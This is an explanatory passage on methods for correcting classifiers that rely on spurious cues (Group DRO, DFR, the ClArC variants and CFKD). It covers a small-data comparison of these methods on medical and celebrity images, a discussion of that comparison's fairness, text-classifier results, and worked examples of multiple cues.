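Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and the sum runs over the n_g examples in group g. In practice, the algorithm uses every group at each step but gives more weight to those with a high loss, so ten cows on sand can count for as much as 490 cows on grass.

This method fails if a large network memorises the ten cows, because their loss then falls close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combine the method with early stopping and a strong penalty on large weights. They also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of images in the group and C is a constant that the engineer sets. For C = 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of 8 images and 0.05 for a group of 392.

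*Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small dataset with groups of equal size. It assumes that the earlier layers have kept the intended features and that the last layer just gives the cue too much weight. Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, which combined layers from clean and skewed training, support this assumption for networks pretrained on ImageNet. Each group can be only as large as the smallest one, so a rare minority group leaves very little data for retraining.

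The *Class Artifact Compensation* (ClArC) methods use a concept activation vector v, the direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to the cue. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) inserts a step that replaces the activations a with

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

where I is the identity matrix, v has length 1, and z is the average activation for images without the cue. The step leaves everything else unchanged but gives every image the same amount of the cue. In the linear classifier with the score x₁ + 4.5x₂, it replaces the ground value x₂ with a constant. If that constant is 0, for neutral ground, the score is x₁ and the classifier is always right. If "without the cue" means sand, the constant is −5 and the score is x₁ − 22.5, so every animal becomes a camel until someone retrains the later layers. If v points partly towards the animal's shape, the projection removes some of the intended feature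 too.

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) adds a penalty, λ(∇f(a) · v)², to the loss instead of changing the activations. The term in brackets is the sensitivity of the output to the cue, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the linear classifier, the sensitivity is 4.5 and the penalty is 20.25λ, so training can lower the total loss by reducing the weight on the ground.

*Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD) creates the missing examples. For each image, a generator makes a counterfactual that changes the classifier's prediction. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then judges whether the class has changed. Suppose the generator turns the grass behind a cow into sand and the classifier predicts "camel". The teacher still sees a cow, so the method adds the picture to the training set with the label "cow". If the generator has changed the animal as well, the teacher agrees with the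 new prediction and the method discards the picture.

CFKD needs no labels for the cue and can work even if every cow in the original data stands on grass. But the generator must be able to change the ground without changing the cow.

### Corrections with eight images per minority group

Delzer and Bender compared these five methods under conditions that a hospital might face, with few images and a very strong cue. They used five image collections:

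- **Squares**: artificial images that the network sorts by the brightness of a small square, with the background's brightness as the cue.
- **Smiling**: photographs of celebrities, with the opacity of an added watermark as the cue for a smile.
- **Blond**: photographs of celebrities, with gender as the cue for blond hair.
- **Camelyon17**: tissue with or without breast cancer metastases, from two hospitals whose images differ in colour.
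- **Follicles**: ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with their size as the cue.

For each of the first four, the researchers made a symmetric and an asymmetric version. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the label in 98% of each class, leaving two minority groups. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly and the other had a 98% majority, leaving one minority group. The training set had 800 images, with 8 in each minority group. Follicles has 1,507 images and a correlation that arose naturally, so the researchers left it unchanged.

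They trained a ResNet-18 on each of the nine datasets. On symmetric Camelyon17, the network reached 99% accuracy on validation data held out from the same biased dataset. On test data with four groups of equal size, its accuracy was 55.3% overall and only 9.2% in the worst group. The network could hardly detect cancer when the colour was misleading, and ordinary validation did not reveal this.

The table gives the average group accuracy and then the worst-group accuracy, both in percent. The methods that need cue labels used the true ones. The bottom row is the unweighted average of the nine settings.

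| Setting | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
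| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
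| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| **Average** | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings, but the highest worst-group accuracy in only four. Delzer and Bender conclude that the explanation-based methods (CFKD and the two ClArC methods) generally did better than DFR and Group DRO.

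The results differ on the medical images. Over the two Camelyon17 settings and Follicles, average group accuracy was very close, at 79.3% for CFKD, 78.7% for RR-ClArC and 77.6% for Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 65.4% for Group DRO and 49.6% for CFKD, the lowest of the five corrections. Three settings are too few to rank the corrections, but these results give a hospital no clear reason to prefer CFKD.

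On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD didn't improve average group accuracy, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers couldn't find the reason by looking at the generated tissue images. The images seemed plausible to them, but it takes a pathologist to judge whether such a change turns healthy tissue into cancer.

### How fair the comparison was

Sidney Bender is one of the inventors of CFKD, and two features of the comparison helped that method. The first is that the researchers replaced the human expert with a teacher network trained on balanced data, in which the cue didn't predict the label. This gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. An engineer with enough balanced data to train such a teacher could use the teacher as the classifier. A human expert would avoid this problem but would have to judge four generated pictures for each training and validation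 image, or about 4,000 pictures per dataset.

The small minority groups also put DFR at a disadvantage. In eight of the nine settings, it had only 32 images for retraining, all taken from the original training set. The network usually classified these correctly already, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. DFR's developers recommend using images that the network hasn't seen. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images, it came a close second to CFKD. Group DRO started from the biased network, although engineers normally use it to train a network from the beginning. The researchers made these choices to give every method the same biased network and the same few images.

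The validation sets made it hard to choose the best version of each correction. All except the one for Follicles contained only two images from each minority group, so accuracy in such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right 40% of the time in a minority group has a 16% chance of getting both images right. If an engineer tried 20 such networks and their results were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one scored 100%. This problem is worst for methods with many settings to try, and RR-ClArC was especially sensitive to its settings.

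The accuracies in the table also depend on every image being labelled for the cue, and only CFKD works without these labels. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with SpRAy, which groups images by their heat maps, but got usable labels in only five of the nine settings. On symmetric Smiling, 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one minority group belonged there. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they drew the groups by hand on a plot. They already knew the cue, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have done the same.

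A correction based on poor labels can be worse than none. On Follicles, RR-ClArC reached 68.8% average group accuracy with SpRAy's labels, compared with 72.5% for the uncorrected network and 79.8% for RR-ClArC with the true labels.

### Results from other benchmarks

Delzer and Bender acknowledge that independent benchmarks have often given mixed results, with ordinary training sometimes matching or beating the correction methods. Those benchmarks didn't include CFKD or RR-ClArC. The data may explain part of the difference. Correction can improve accuracy a lot when a cue matches the label in 98% of cases and the uncorrected network gets almost every exception wrong, but removing a cue can't restore accuracy that fell mainly because the new images are harder.

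The text-classifier experiments in *UNMASK* show how much the result depends on the task. In one task, detecting abusive comments, mentions of groups such as religious minorities are an unintended cue. DFR raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. Although DFR used patterns that the method had found by itself, it did about as well as an earlier version that used hand-labelled groups and reached 70.1% with BERT.

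On natural language inference, DFR was no better than ordinary training. The best method there trained a small model on the cues alone and combined it with the main model, so that learning the cues helped the main model less during training. With extra weight on rare groups, this method raised BERT's accuracy on the word-overlap test by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen from 52.4% to 65.0%. On the abusive comments, the same method reached only 64.7% in the worst group, well below DFR.

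A correction can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. The researchers compared the patterns from *UNMASK* with a simpler list of words, using the combined model without the extra weights on the comments. With the patterns, the classifier was more accurate on harmless comments that mentioned any of eight groups of people, but it missed more abusive comments about every one of them, because the mention itself counted less towards classifying a comment as abusive.

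### When there is more than one cue

Removing one cue can make a classifier rely more on another. Suppose every cow in the training set stands on grass and has a photographer's watermark, while every camel stands on sand without one. Let the shape equal y, which is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let the ground and the watermark each equal 5y. The maximum-margin solution gives the shape a weight of 1/51 and the two cues 5/51 each. For a typical cow, the shape supplies 2% of the score and each cue 49%.

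An engineer who notices the watermark might remove it from all the pictures and retrain the classifier. The weights are then 1/26 for the shape and 5/26 for the ground, so the ground supplies 96% of the score. A cow on sand with a watermark used to score (1 − 25 + 25)/51, just above zero and therefore correct, because the watermark offset the sand. Without the watermark, it scores (1 − 25)/26, and the classifier labels it a camel.

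Delzer and Bender planned only one cue for each dataset and leave open how several would have affected the corrections. They also found others by accident. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped some images by a black bar that happened to appear only in images of healthy tissue, and in Blond it often grouped the faces by background colour. The researchers had no labels for these cues, so they couldn't check whether the corrections had changed the networks' reliance on them.

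Methods that need examples from every group soon run out of data as the number of cues grows, because each yes/no cue doubles the number of groups. With two classes, one cue makes four groups and three cues make sixteen. If two cues each independently agree with the label in 98% of cases, a set of 1,000 images will contain on average 0.4 images in which both cues disagree with the label. In theory, CFKD can handle several cues at once, because its generator can produce a separate image for each feature the classifier uses.

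Testing only for the cue that the engineer removed won't reveal the problem. In the example, a cow on grass without a watermark scored 0.02 before the correction and scores 1 afterwards, so the correction would pass a test that varied only the watermark.
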